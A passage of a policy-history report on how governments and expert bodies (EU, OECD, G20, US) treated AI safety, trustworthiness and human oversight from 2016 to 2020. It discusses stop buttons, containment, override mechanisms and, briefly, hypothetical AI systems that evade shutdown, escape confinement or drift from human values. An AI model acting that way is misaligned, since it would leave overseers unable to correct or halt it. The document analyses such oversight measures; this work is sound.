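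He was arguing for a specific measure, a ban, and he repeated the argument often. He had already told the General Assembly that the prospect of such machines was "morally repugnant", according to Ynetnews' *UN chief warns of technology's 'serious dangers'*. But like the fifth principle of the Lords' AI code, a ban covers only powers that people deliberately give to machines, so it would not apply to a power-grid system that blocked an order to stop.

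Guterres also told the Lisbon audience that treaties were usually too slow, because the technology would be "already very different" by the time governments had ratified one. He made an exception for autonomous weapons, which he wanted banned. In a message on the United Nations website, he said that flexible norms and self-regulation could cover much of AI, with binding law "when needed, as in the case of lethal autonomous weapons".

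UN members would have had to agree on which weapons to ban. A treaty that used the narrow French or British definition might have covered very little.

### Boris Johnson's thundercloud

Boris Johnson opened *PM speech to the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2019), delivered on 24 September 2019, with a broader statement about control than any of the other leaders made. He said print, the steam engine, aviation and the atomic age had brought new tools "which we controlled", but "that is not necessarily the case in the digital age". May had used past inventions to show that societies adapt, while Johnson raised the possibility that this time might be different.

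Johnson then explained that he meant surveillance. He said that people could hardly conceal their thoughts from Google, and that household devices would record every habit and store it in a "giant dark thundercloud" of data. Nobody would control when it burst. "A future Alexa will pretend to take orders", he said, while watching its owner. Researchers on loss of control also worry about machines that only seem to obey, but Johnson's Alexa would be spying for somebody else. He asked how anyone could know that the machines had not been "insidiously programmed to fool us", which again assumes a human programmer with bad intentions. The danger he took most seriously was "digital authoritarianism", which he called an emerging reality and not a dystopian fantasy.

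Johnson treated extinction as a joke, saying AI might mean helpful robots caring for the elderly or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". He then raised the prospect of "terrifying limbless chickens" from synthetic biology, recalled that people in 1829 had thought the human body could not withstand the speed of Stephenson's *Rocket*, an early steam locomotive, and attacked opponents of vaccination. He rejected all "anti-scientific pessimism", in effect grouping people worried about extreme risks from AI with those who had feared trains and those who opposed vaccines. Delegates responded with laughs and baffled looks, according to Dawn's *Limbless chickens, killer robots* (2019).

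Johnson invited the world to a 2020 summit in London on common principles for emerging technology, much like the one the Lords had requested. On this point he went further than his government had in its reply to them.

### The speeches beside the strategies

The five-level scale was made for documents, but it gives a rough comparison.

| Speaker | Main danger | Role of the remark | Speech or interview | Same government's documents |
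|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | hostile users | precaution | 3 | 3 and 4 |
| Putin, 2017 | one country's monopoly | claim about national power | 1, doubtfully | at least 1 |
| May, 2018 | malicious users, bias | promotion of British AI | 1 | at least 1; 2 in the reply to the Lords |
| Macron, 2018 | losing the race, opaque algorithms | case for investment | at least 1 | 3 |
| Xi, 2018 | unspecified | instruction to officials | 2 | 2 |
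| Guterres, 2018 | autonomous weapons | argument for a ban | 2 | none |
| Johnson, 2019 | surveillance | warning, with a joke about extinction | 3 | 2 |

Johnson is the only speaker who scores higher than his government's documents. He does so because he mentioned terminators, and the scale counts any mention of the subject. Obama is the other speaker at level 3. He took the possibility more seriously than Johnson did, but told his security advisers to leave it for later. The American research plan went further than Obama did by listing four lines of research.

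None of the seven leaders saw AI systems themselves as the main danger. Putin and Macron worried about who would win, Guterres about weapons, and Obama, May and Johnson about people misusing the technology. Xi did not specify a risk. This matches the strategies, where safety usually meant the safety of particular applications. It also suited politicians, because governments could already oppose a hostile state and could regulate a careless company or fund its rivals, while in 2018 it was much harder to say what they should do about a machine that nobody had built.

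A leader giving a speech also has more to lose than an official drafting a long document. A paragraph on extinction in a research plan may go almost unnoticed, while Johnson's brief reference to killer robots made headlines.

### How far famous speeches can be trusted as evidence

The sample of seven speakers is small and leaves out the leaders of Germany, India, Japan and Canada. It also favors famous remarks. People remember Putin's lesson for one alarming sentence, and would be unlikely to remember a dull remark about testing standards. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) credits Putin with bringing AI "to the forefront of international politics", so his sentence may be better evidence of what other governments began to worry about than of what Russian officials thought.

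The records are also uneven. The Kremlin's English transcript, as reposted at the time, contains only Putin's opening remarks, so most foreign readers got the sentence about ruling the world from news agencies and broadcasters. Xinhua edited Xi's words before publication. Politburo study sessions are partly meant to send signals to lower officials and improve leaders' images, according to the scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted by DigiChina. By contrast, the British government published the full text of May's and Johnson's speeches.

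What leaders said about AI depended heavily on their audience. The day after his *Wired* interview appeared, Obama spoke at a science conference in Pittsburgh. In his *Remarks at the White House Frontiers Conference at Carnegie Mellon University* (Obama, 2016), he praised researchers for harnessing AI "for the good of all of us" and mentioned no danger from it. Someone who read only that speech would conclude that he had never thought about superintelligence. His account in *Wired* of what he had told his security team is the strongest evidence in the sample, because it describes an instruction to officials as well as an opinion.

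At an online AI conference on 4 December 2020, Putin said that all risks from AI should be thought through beforehand, according to TASS's *Putin calls for analysis of all AI-related risks*. He compared AI with nuclear energy, whose use depended on humans. He also warned that countries which "slept through" a technological breakthrough had been swept from the stage of history overnight, according to TASS's *Artificial intelligence is not about hype, it will not 'fade away'*.

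## How an EU expert group defined trustworthy AI and dealt with long-term risk, 2018 to 2019

In June 2018 the European Commission asked 52 outside experts to work out what kind of AI Europe should want. In April 2019 they published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which formally defined the phrase "trustworthy AI". They also argued for months about whether the EU should rule out some uses of AI, and about machines that might escape human control, a subject that most national strategies and most leaders had passed over. On both matters they published less in April than some of them had drafted.

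### The word in computer security

"Trustworthy" was a term in computer security long before officials applied it to AI. In the 1980s the US Department of Defense graded "trusted" computer systems by how well they kept secrets. Engineers later distinguished "trusted" from "trustworthy". The security of a whole system depends on its trusted components, but those components are trustworthy only if they won't fail. In 1999 *Trust in Cyberspace*, a report by a committee of the US National Research Council, called a networked system trustworthy if it does what people expect, and nothing else, despite breakdowns, operators' mistakes and attacks. In January 2002, after a run of damaging computer worms, Bill Gates wrote a memo to Microsoft's staff making "trustworthy computing" the company's highest priority. He meant computing as dependable and secure as electricity or the telephone.

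Trustworthiness in this older sense is mostly robustness, but the words "and nothing else" also rule out actions the operators did not expect, even without faults or attackers. An example would be a power-grid system that cut off poor districts to save money.

In the American research plan of 2016, officials wanted AI systems to be "reliable, dependable, and trustworthy". They probably took the word "trustworthy" from cybersecurity, since the programme behind the plan also coordinates federal research in that field. Yet a 2022 comparison of American policy documents, including this plan, found no variant of "trustworthy AI" in any of them before the EU expert group's draft of December 2018. Both observations can be true if "variant" means a name for a category of AI. The American officials listed "trustworthy" among other good qualities, while the EU expert group made "trustworthy AI" the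 name of a category and defined it.

This makes it hard to trace later American uses to Europe. A February 2019 executive order, issued two months after the EU draft, mentioned "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems". The timing suggests European influence, but the wording is closer to the 2016 plan.

### Fifty-two experts and nine months

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) is an insider's account of the expert group. Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knew the arguments at first hand but had an interest in defending the result. At the request of EU leaders, the Commission presented a European AI strategy in April 2018 with three parts: investment, preparation for social and economic change, and an ethical and legal framework. For the framework, the experts were to write ethics guidelines for people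 who build or use AI, and then recommendations to governments on policy and investment.

The Commission chose members from 28 countries, 44% of them women. They had six months to write a draft of the guidelines and three more to revise it. Many people, including members of the group, criticised this timetable. Smuha mentions another Commission expert group that had the same nine months but only nine members.

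Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members of the expert group for their article *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Lobbying associations brought industry's total to 26, exactly half the group. Its members also included four ethics specialists and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told Klöver and Fanta that industry dominated too much and pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection.

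The other members included two philosophers, Thomas Metzinger of the University of Mainz and Luciano Floridi of Oxford, and Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist who worked on the ethics of AI. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to create Skype and co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, was also a member.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) explained why the group chose the term. Trustworthy AI would be its "north star", because people would get the full benefit of AI only if they could trust it. The group expected trust to lead more people and firms to use AI and to make Europe more competitive. It also hoped that ethics would inspire "a unique brand of AI".

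Metzinger described the commercial reasoning more bluntly in an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), a German magazine for academics. He said Europe had already lost the technological race with the United States and China in some areas, though nobody wanted to admit it. If American and Chinese technology was not ethically trustworthy, Europe could make trustworthy technology its selling point. Metzinger thought this basic idea was exactly right, although he had harshly criticised the guidelines two years earlier.

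The name "trustworthy AI", chosen to encourage use, draws attention to how confident users feel. Japan's draft guidelines of 2017 instead used the word "controllability", which describes a property that engineers can try to test.

### The definition in the draft and the final text

The experts derived principles from rights, and practical requirements from those principles. In the draft's example, the right to human dignity leads to the principle of autonomy, under which people make their own choices about their lives, and autonomy leads to informed consent. The draft took its five principles from AI4People, a project with Floridi as lead author. The project had condensed several dozen existing principles into four already used in medical ethics and added "explicability", which means that people can understand how a system works and hold somebody accountable for it.

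| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | ethical purpose (including respect for the law); technical robustness | lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | ten | seven |

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some objected that it mixed up law and ethics, so that a company might treat obeying the law as one ethical choice among several. Smuha reports that a small "legal task force" then went through the text, and that the group made lawfulness a separate component of trustworthy AI. The final guidelines offer advice only on the ethical and robust components. Their instruction on the lawful component is to comply with whatever laws apply.

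The expert group dropped the principle of beneficence, or doing good. Smuha lists it among the most controversial points but does not give the arguments. The group may have dropped it because it is easier to ask a company to avoid harming people than to require every product to improve the world.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page about the final text, summarises the seven requirements:

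- "human agency and oversight", so that people can make informed decisions and supervise the system
- "technical robustness and safety", so that the system works reliably and does as little unintended harm as possible
- protection of personal data, and care over its quality
- openness about how a system works and what it can and can't do
- fair treatment of different groups, and access for people with disabilities
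- benefits for society and the environment, including for future generations
- clear responsibility for results, with audits and a way to get redress

In the draft, robustness and safety were separate requirements. Safety meant that a system will "do what it is supposed to do" without harming people, resources or the environment. In its comments on the draft, *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, Jaan Tallinn's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge singled out these two requirements as particularly important. The final text put them under one heading, which made it easier to overlook that a robust system can still be unsafe if its goal is wrong.

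### Fallback plans, stop buttons and degrees of oversight

The experts used "technical robustness and safety" to cover resistance to attack, fallback plans and general safety, accuracy, and reproducible results. One danger they had in mind was that a slight change to the data can make an image-recognition program mistake a school bus for an ostrich, a weakness someone could use to deceive the program.

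A fallback plan is what a system does when something goes wrong. The experts wrote that the system may either switch from a statistical method learned from data to fixed rules written by people, or stop and ask a human operator before going on. For example, if an AI system for a power grid started receiving impossible sensor readings, it could switch to a simple rule such as "keep every line below 80% of its capacity", or call the engineer on duty.

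Both forms work only if a person or part of the system notices a problem. A broken sensor is fairly easy to notice, but a grid system that pursues the wrong goal with accurate data and high confidence may not set off any alarm, in which case the fallback plan would not start.

The final text describes three degrees of human oversight. With a *human in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes. For the grid, an engineer would approve each switching operation, which is impossible where the system has to act within a fraction of a second. The experts accepted that this degree of control is often neither possible nor desirable. With a *human on the loop*, people help design the system and then monitor it, so the engineer would watch the screens and step in when needed. With a *human in command*, people oversee all of the system's activity and its effects on society,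 and decide whether and when to use it. Catelijne Muller, who had argued for the human-in-command approach in 2017, was now a member of the expert group.

The choice between the three depends on the use. In the draft, the experts asked for more testing and stricter governance the more autonomy a system has. In the final text, they asked for more testing and stricter governance the less oversight a person can exercise. The final wording is better for this report because it starts from what people are able to do. It implies that a system nobody can oversee should receive the strictest governance, but the guidelines do not specify a point at which testing can no longer make up for missing control.

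In its final assessment list, a set of questions for developers, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether a self-learning or autonomous system has a stop button or another safe way to abort an operation. It also asked whether that would stop the process entirely, stop part of it, or hand control to a person. These questions were more practical than most strategies of the time. But like the Japanese experts, the group treated stopping as a feature that developers add, and did not ask whether a system might learn to avoid being stopped. In the draft, the group had come close to another of the research topics that Bostrom sent to the White House in 2016. It wanted AI systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", which is roughly what Bostrom called scalable oversight.

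The group did not have time to try out its questions before April 2019, so it published them as a pilot version. Organisations tested them from June to December, and the group published a revised list in July 2020.

### The passage on longer-term concerns

A short section of the draft, headed "Potential longer-term concerns", opens with a warning that the subject had proved "highly controversial" and that the members had not agreed. It then gives three examples of dangers that might arise in the distant future.

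*Artificial consciousness* would mean AI systems that have experiences. According to the footnote, such systems might suffer, possibly in very large numbers, and might need rights. *Artificial moral agents* would form their own moral judgements and act on them, which could make it hard to hold people responsible for the results.

The third example is *recursively self-improving AGI*, the chain of ever more powerful successors that the White House had discussed in 2016. According to the footnote, this could "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully, because nobody could be sure the goals would survive the process. If, to take an invented figure, each generation had a 99% chance of passing its goals on intact, the chance that the original goals would survive 100 generations would be 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The American research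 plan of 2016 had raised the same problem.

Set beside each other, the two versions show what the group cut:

| Part of the passage | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day AI | "domain-specific", with people specifying its targets | the same |
| Name for the dangers | "critical long-term concerns", though "speculative" | "hypothetical long-term concerns" |
| Likelihood and harm | probability perhaps very low, harm possibly very high | "high-impact", with uncertain developments |
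| Examples | three, in the main text | five, in a footnote |
| How people might lose control | AGI may lose its alignment with human values | cut |
| View of the sceptics | no agreement among members | "many others believe these to be unrealistic" |
| What to do | "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks | "regular assessments of these topics" |

The footnote in the final version gives five examples, which are AGI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, superintelligence and "transformative AI". The list is longer than in the draft, but it gives no reason why anyone might worry about these things. The European Parliament had similarly edited Mady Delvaux's recital in 2017, keeping the prediction that AI might surpass people but removing the mention of danger.

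Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section on long-term risks had disappeared completely, apart from a hint in a footnote. This slightly exaggerates the cut, since a three-sentence paragraph remained in the main text. The loss of the spending proposal was more serious. The group did not specify who should carry out the "regular assessments" or how often, so they were not a firm commitment.

The draft and the final text are both at level 3 on the five-level scale. The draft does not reach level 4 because "invest resources" is too vague for a research ministry to act on. The final text barely reaches level 3, because it lists AGI and superintelligence as possible concerns without describing any harm they could do.

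### Who wanted the passage out

Metzinger was one of the members behind the original section. According to Klöver and Fanta, he conceded that the scenarios were very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. The draft's reasoning was that a small probability can still matter if the harm is large enough. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would kill a million people has the same expected toll as the certain deaths of a thousand. The draft treated the probability of such rare events, AGI among them, as impossible to calculate, so it proposed research to reduce the uncertainty first.

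Häggström, a mathematician in Gothenburg who has written about risks from advanced AI, helped from outside the group. He commented on the draft in January 2019, and towards the end of the group's work he and Metzinger prepared some passages together, but none of these reached the final text. The day after the guidelines came out, Häggström wrote on his blog that he shared Metzinger's disappointment, and quoted his complaint that the "genuine normative substance" on long-term risks had been destroyed. Tallinn has funded research on existential risk, so he probably agreed with them, but neither Smuha nor Klöver and Fanta report what he said in the meetings.

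Dignum and Floridi were the best-known opponents. Klöver and Fanta report that both threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Their report is based on interviews with Metzinger and other members, and it does not include a reply from Dignum or Floridi. Floridi had already argued in a 2016 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible, and that worrying about them was an irresponsible distraction from real evils.

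There was also a practical case for cutting the section. The group was writing for people who build and use AI, and a bank that uses it to assess loans doesn't need a paragraph on superintelligence. Companies might have taken the advice about bias or security less seriously if they found it next to a discussion of conscious machines. Witnesses had similarly complained to the House of Lords that remote threats drew attention away from immediate ones. The draft probably made this problem worse by discussing machine suffering alongside systems that lose their alignment with human values, because readers who found the first idea absurd might otherwise have taken the second seriously.

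The argument from credibility is reasonable for the assessment list, which developers were supposed to use at work, but less convincing for a separate section that recommended only studying the question. The claim that the dangers were unrealistic also relied on AI staying "domain-specific". On 14 February 2019, the day of one of the group's last meetings, the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could summarise, translate and answer questions without training for each task. GPT-2 was not quite domain-specific, although it did most of these tasks badly and few people would have called it a step towards AGI. The sentence containing that term stayed in the guidelines.

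According to Smuha, members' views on AGI often did not depend on whether they came from companies, academia or civil society, and the same was true of the public comments. Members agreed that long-term risks in general were worth assessing, but disagreed over whether AGI and artificial moral agents were such risks. They were still debating this in the last hour of their last meeting, in March 2019.

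The group's rules help explain the outcome. It had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. Smuha presents this as a safeguard that prevented any single interest from imposing its views on the rest. But it also made it easier for a few determined members to remove a passage than for its supporters to keep it. A threat to resign would have been especially powerful in March, when the deadline was imminent.

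### How the red lines became concerns

Industry played a clearer part in the other dispute. Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of drawing up "red lines", meaning things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and, as Klöver and Fanta report, arrived at a list that included:

- research on autonomous weapons
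- scoring citizens, as Chinese authorities were doing
- identifying people automatically by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

Metzinger said the industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. According to Pachl, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association DigitalEurope, made sure it was. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to the two journalists, so their account comes from one side.

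Much of this had happened by December 2018. The draft lists the four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI" and notes that members disagreed about how far they were concerns. But elsewhere in the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". This amounted to a red line, though the draft did not call it one. The final text dropped it and allows scoring where there is a clear justification and the measures are proportionate and fair.

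The final guidelines contain some non-negotiable principles, although Metzinger said none remained. Smuha quotes a passage stating that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be weighed against other interests. According to another passage, a system "should not proceed in that form" if no acceptable compromise exists. But Metzinger was right about particular uses, because the guidelines do not rule out any specific application. Each company or government has to decide for itself whether its facial recognition system violates human dignity, though it is poorly placed to judge a system it has paid for.

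Industry also had an argument against a flat ban, since the same technique can serve very different purposes. The draft itself mentions fraud and terrorist financing as cases where automatic identification may be desirable, and such a ban would cover these too. This is a good reason to write narrow prohibitions with exceptions, as the EU later did in its AI Act, but a weaker reason to have no prohibitions.

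The risks behind the red lines had little in common with those in the passage on AGI. Facial recognition and citizen scoring already existed, and people controlled them. Autonomous weapons were the exception. In the draft, members feared that these could lead to an "uncontrollable arms race" and to fighting in which people gave up nearly all control. Even this fear was closer to Guterres's worry about people handing powers to machines than to the fear of a system escaping its makers.

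### The charge of ethics washing

In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, an opinion article for the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He used "ethics washing" to describe a wider practice in which companies organise debates about ethics to look responsible, and legislators have a reason to wait as long as the debate continues. Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019) reports that he also applied this criticism to technology companies' funding of universities, and called on academics to take control of the debate from industry. One of his examples was a Facebook-funded institute for AI ethics in Munich.

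The strongest support for the charge is that the group put its voluntary guidelines ahead of new laws. Klöver and Fanta report that it broke off its discussion of new laws in November 2018 because it feared the guidelines would be late. DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, could be content with that. The draft's talk of a "brand" also fits Metzinger's complaint that trustworthy AI was partly a marketing story.

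Smuha had several replies. The Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, and an expert group has no power to write binding ones, so she thought critics should have addressed that complaint to the Commission. Many EU laws, such as those on data protection and product liability, already applied to AI. The final text also states that it is not meant to replace or discourage regulation. And in their June 2019 policy recommendations, the same 52 people asked the EU to explore binding rules for the "critical concerns" and to consider compulsory audits of systems that significantly affect people's lives.

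Smuha's replies answer most of the charge about delay. The draft had promised the recommendations for May 2019, so the interruption probably delayed them by about a month, and the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. Nobody can know whether the Commission would have moved faster without the guidelines. The replies about content are weaker. The group's lack of power to ban anything does not explain why it could not describe some uses as unacceptable, since advice with red lines would still have been voluntary.

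Metzinger himself signed the document. Any member could have published a dissenting opinion, and none did, although a note on the first page says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement. In 2020 Metzinger and another philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, described the group's few ethicists as a fig leaf.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Metzinger also objected to the term "trustworthy AI". In extracts from his article in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls it "conceptual nonsense", because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. Philosophers often distinguish trust, which can be betrayed, from reliance. Annette Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. They relied on him, but he would not have betrayed them by staying in bed one day. Likewise, a machine that fails does not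 betray its users, even if the failure kills them.

An AI system's technical quality can make an untrustworthy owner more dangerous, because a government that wants to track its opponents will find a robust, accurate system more useful than a faulty one. Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, a later opinion article on EU policy, made this point about governments such as Hungary's and companies such as Facebook, though it called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable".

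The expert group answered the objection in its final text, explaining that "trustworthy" describes the whole arrangement around an AI system, including the people and organisations that build and run it. This meets the logical point but makes trustworthiness harder to test, because a laboratory can measure a program's accuracy but not whether a company will behave well next year. "Nonsense" is also too strong, since computer-security engineers had been calling systems trustworthy since the 1990s without supposing that computers make promises. The word becomes a problem when it is used in both the engineers' sense and the moral one.

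The 2022 analysis that compared the American documents also found at least five meanings in the phrase. For a program that examines photographs of skin for signs of cancer, they would be roughly these:

- The program works properly and safely.
- It deserves the trust of the doctors and patients who use it or come across it.
- Those doctors and patients consider it trustworthy.
- They experience it as trustworthy, perhaps because it is pleasant to use.
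- It deserves everybody's trust, including that of patients whose skin colour was rare in its training data.

The expert group's definition concerns whether a system deserves trust, but the group chose the name because trust would lead more people to use AI, and that depends on whether people feel trust. Patients may trust a program that misses half the tumours because it has a well-designed screen and a reassuring tone, while an ugly screen may frighten them away from an excellent program. A company can win more trust without making its system more deserving of it, and advertising is usually cheaper than testing.

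## How the phrase "trustworthy AI" spread, 2019 to 2020

In April 2019, an EU expert group published guidelines that defined "trustworthy AI" as lawful, ethical and robust. Within twenty months, governments had put the phrase into a set of OECD principles, a G20 statement, several national strategies and an American executive order, but few of these documents included the definition. The documents used similar labels but differed much more in their provisions for stopping or containing an AI system. American officials wrote the most demanding provisions, and they may not have taken either the word "trustworthy" or the idea behind it from Europe.

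### The OECD principles of May 2019

The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies that coordinates economic policy. In May 2018 one of its committees decided to have a group of experts draft principles to "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The group, more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Ministers adopted the resulting *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, though it is not legally binding.

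The OECD committee approved its final draft in mid-March 2019, about three weeks before the EU published its guidelines. The OECD's experts could have read the EU's December 2018 draft, but the three-part definition was not yet public.

The governments agreed on definitions of five terms, including "AI system" and "stakeholders", but did not define "trustworthy". Readers have to infer its meaning from the five principles, which cover growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness, and accountability. These overlap with most of the EU group's seven requirements. The main one without its own principle is human oversight, which the EU group had put first. The OECD mentions it only as an example of a safeguard, "capacity for human determination". The governments kept the EU group's commercial motive, since they wanted to make trustworthiness "a competitive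 parameter in the global marketplace".

In the 2019 wording of Principle 1.4, AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe" for as long as they exist. They should work properly and create no "unreasonable safety risk", whether people use them as expected, misuse them in ways that someone could have foreseen, or run them in difficult circumstances. Under two further paragraphs, the people who build and run AI should keep records of data, processes and decisions, and manage risks at every stage, "including privacy, digital security, safety and bias".

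For an AI system that balances a power grid, this would mean showing that it can cope with broken sensors and hackers, and keeping records that let an investigator reconstruct a blackout. The principle does not address whether the engineer on duty can switch the system off.

### The G20's copy

Japan chaired the G20 in 2019, and trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. One of the three Japanese chairs headed the communications ministry, which had asked the G7 in 2016 to make human control of AI a separate principle. The ministers endorsed non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's, without a separate one on human control (G20, 2019). They listed the challenges of AI as privacy, security, ethics, digital divides, a lack of skills and changes in the labour market, and did not mention loss of control.

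The G20 (2019) copied the OECD's principle 1.4 word for word into its annex but left out the preamble and definitions, so the annex doesn't define the "AI actors" to whom the principles apply. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, which include considering long-term public investment in research on trustworthy AI.

The G20 text added China, Russia and India, which had not signed up to the OECD principles. All three accepted a document that mentions human rights and democratic values. Leaving "trustworthy" undefined probably made this easier, because each government could interpret the word to fit its own policy.

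### What the OECD added in 2024

The OECD's governments revised their text twice after chatbots reached the general public. In November 2023 they changed the definition of an AI system. The old definition referred to "human-defined objectives", which implies that a person chose the goal. The new one covers "explicit or implicit objectives", so it includes a system that follows an unwritten goal it picked up in training. This matters for value alignment because an unstated goal is hard to check against what people intended.

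In May 2024 ministers revised the OECD principles, adding part of what the OECD had left out in 2019. Under a new paragraph in principle 1.4, mechanisms should exist, "as appropriate", to let people safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". Ministers moved the paragraphs on records and risk management to the principle on accountability. Elsewhere, they changed "capacity for human determination" to "capacity for human agency and oversight", using the EU expert group's name for its first requirement.

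The new paragraph is stronger than a request for a stop button because it concerns whether people can actually override the system. A program running a power grid would not meet this standard if it ignored its stop button. But the phrase "as appropriate" lets developers decide when override mechanisms are necessary.

In its report proposing the override clause, the OECD (2024) cited discussion of "humans losing control over AI systems" at Britain's November 2023 summit as its reason. It left that reason out of the principle itself, but listed the change first when it announced the revisions. Yet a post on the OECD's website, *Evolving with innovation* (2024), presents the principles as addressing "tangible AI risks" such as privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect official views, but it shows that people close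 to the work could support an override clause without wanting to link it to loss of control.

### EU member states and the standards committee

The definition spread more easily inside the EU, where many governments did not yet have a full strategy when the guidelines appeared. Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands adopted the expert group's concept. Malta went furthest, with an ethical framework called *Towards Trustworthy AI* and plans for a national programme to certify AI systems. The expert group had moved AGI into a footnote, so any ministry that adopted only the seven requirements left out long-term risk.

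Italy, Lithuania, South Korea and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on its principles. Türkiye also created a "Trustworthy AI Trust Stamp" for approved products.

Engineers were working on the term separately. SC 42, the joint committee that writes international standards for AI, set up a group to study trustworthiness at its first meeting in April 2018, two months before the EU expert group was formed. According to NITRD, American officials took part through NIST, the federal standards agency. In May 2020 the committee published a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24028, which defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way.

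This definition suits a laboratory better than the EU's, because it asks for evidence that a system meets expectations. But a program that misses a fifth of tumours would meet expectations if doctors expected no better. The committee covered controllability, including points at which an operator can take over from the system, and threats such as corrupted training data. It set no requirements and left levels of trustworthiness out of scope, so companies have no standard to pass or fail.

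### The American research plan of June 2019

The American research plan is a good place to check whether the language of trust replaced the language of safety, because the 2016 text was later revised and readers can compare the two versions. Officials asked for comments in September 2018 and received nearly 50. According to NITRD, the responses affirmed every part of the 2016 plan and called for greater attention to making AI trustworthy.

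The officials kept Strategy 4, on safety and security, and added a passage of about a page before it, headed "Creating robust and trustworthy AI systems". Much of the passage is about attacks. NITRD wrote that people had found ways to make AI "do the wrong thing, learn the wrong thing, or reveal the wrong thing". An attacker might alter an image to fool a program, corrupt the data it learns from, or extract private information from the finished model. The officials admitted that solutions "remain elusive".

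Beyond attacks, the passage also calls for methods to build, test, release and contain AI safely. The officials insisted that these methods keep pace as AI becomes more capable and complex. The 2016 plan had already listed confinement, but the demand that methods keep pace was new. It implies that a method that works for one generation of systems may fail for the next, since a more capable system could find a way out of confinement that its predecessor missed.

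The officials also wanted safety measures that human evaluators could understand. This is sensible, but it may conflict with the demand for scaling. They had warned a few paragraphs earlier that more capable systems would probably be more complex and harder to verify, so the systems that most needed containment might be the hardest for evaluators to understand.

The update kept the 2016 paragraph on long-term safety and value alignment, including recursive self-improvement and all four research aims, as well as the warning about goal misspecification. It therefore rates level 4 on the five-level scale, as the original did, but slightly more securely because it includes one more measure to address the danger.

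In a document that gave the word "trustworthy" new prominence, American officials kept what they had written about loss of control and added to it. This is strong evidence that trust language did not simply replace safety language.

In one sentence of the 2019 US plan, officials probably did replace "safety" with "trustworthy". NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018) prints comments from AAAI, the AI researchers' society. AAAI repeated its earlier advice that "AI Safety Engineering" should learn from other fields, because "loss of control" of AI was no different from that of other "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". In the 2019 plan, officials wrote that "engineering trustworthy AI systems" could borrow from fields that had dealt with "potential misbehavior" of "non-AI autonomous or semi-autonomous systems". The two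 sentences are so alike that officials probably adapted AAAI's, also changing "loss of control" to "misbehavior". They did not take up AAAI's suggestion of using AI to detect dangerous behaviour in other systems and safely shut them down.

The list of research programmes beside Strategy 4 is more worrying than any change of wording. It covers what agencies had started since 2016:

- federal guidance on self-driving vehicles, with fourteen companies publishing voluntary safety assessments by May 2019
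- two programmes on AI security at IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies
- one programme on deception of AI systems at DARPA, its military counterpart
- a general commitment by the Defense Department to lead in "military ethics and AI safety"

None of the named programmes is about value alignment, self-modifying systems or containment. The list may be incomplete, but an agency that had funded work on one of the four long-term aims would have had good reason to mention it. The aims had remained in writing for three years, apparently without a dedicated programme.

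### "Governable" AI and Executive Order 13960

The Defense Department demanded an off switch more plainly, without using the word "trustworthy". In October 2019 its panel of outside advisers, the Defense Innovation Board, proposed that military AI should be "responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable, and governable", according to the board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five principles in February 2020. Under the fifth, the department promised to build AI with "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

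A 2012 directive already required human control of automated weapons, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. The Pentagon's new principle also covers other military uses, such as a program that scans aerial images for targets.

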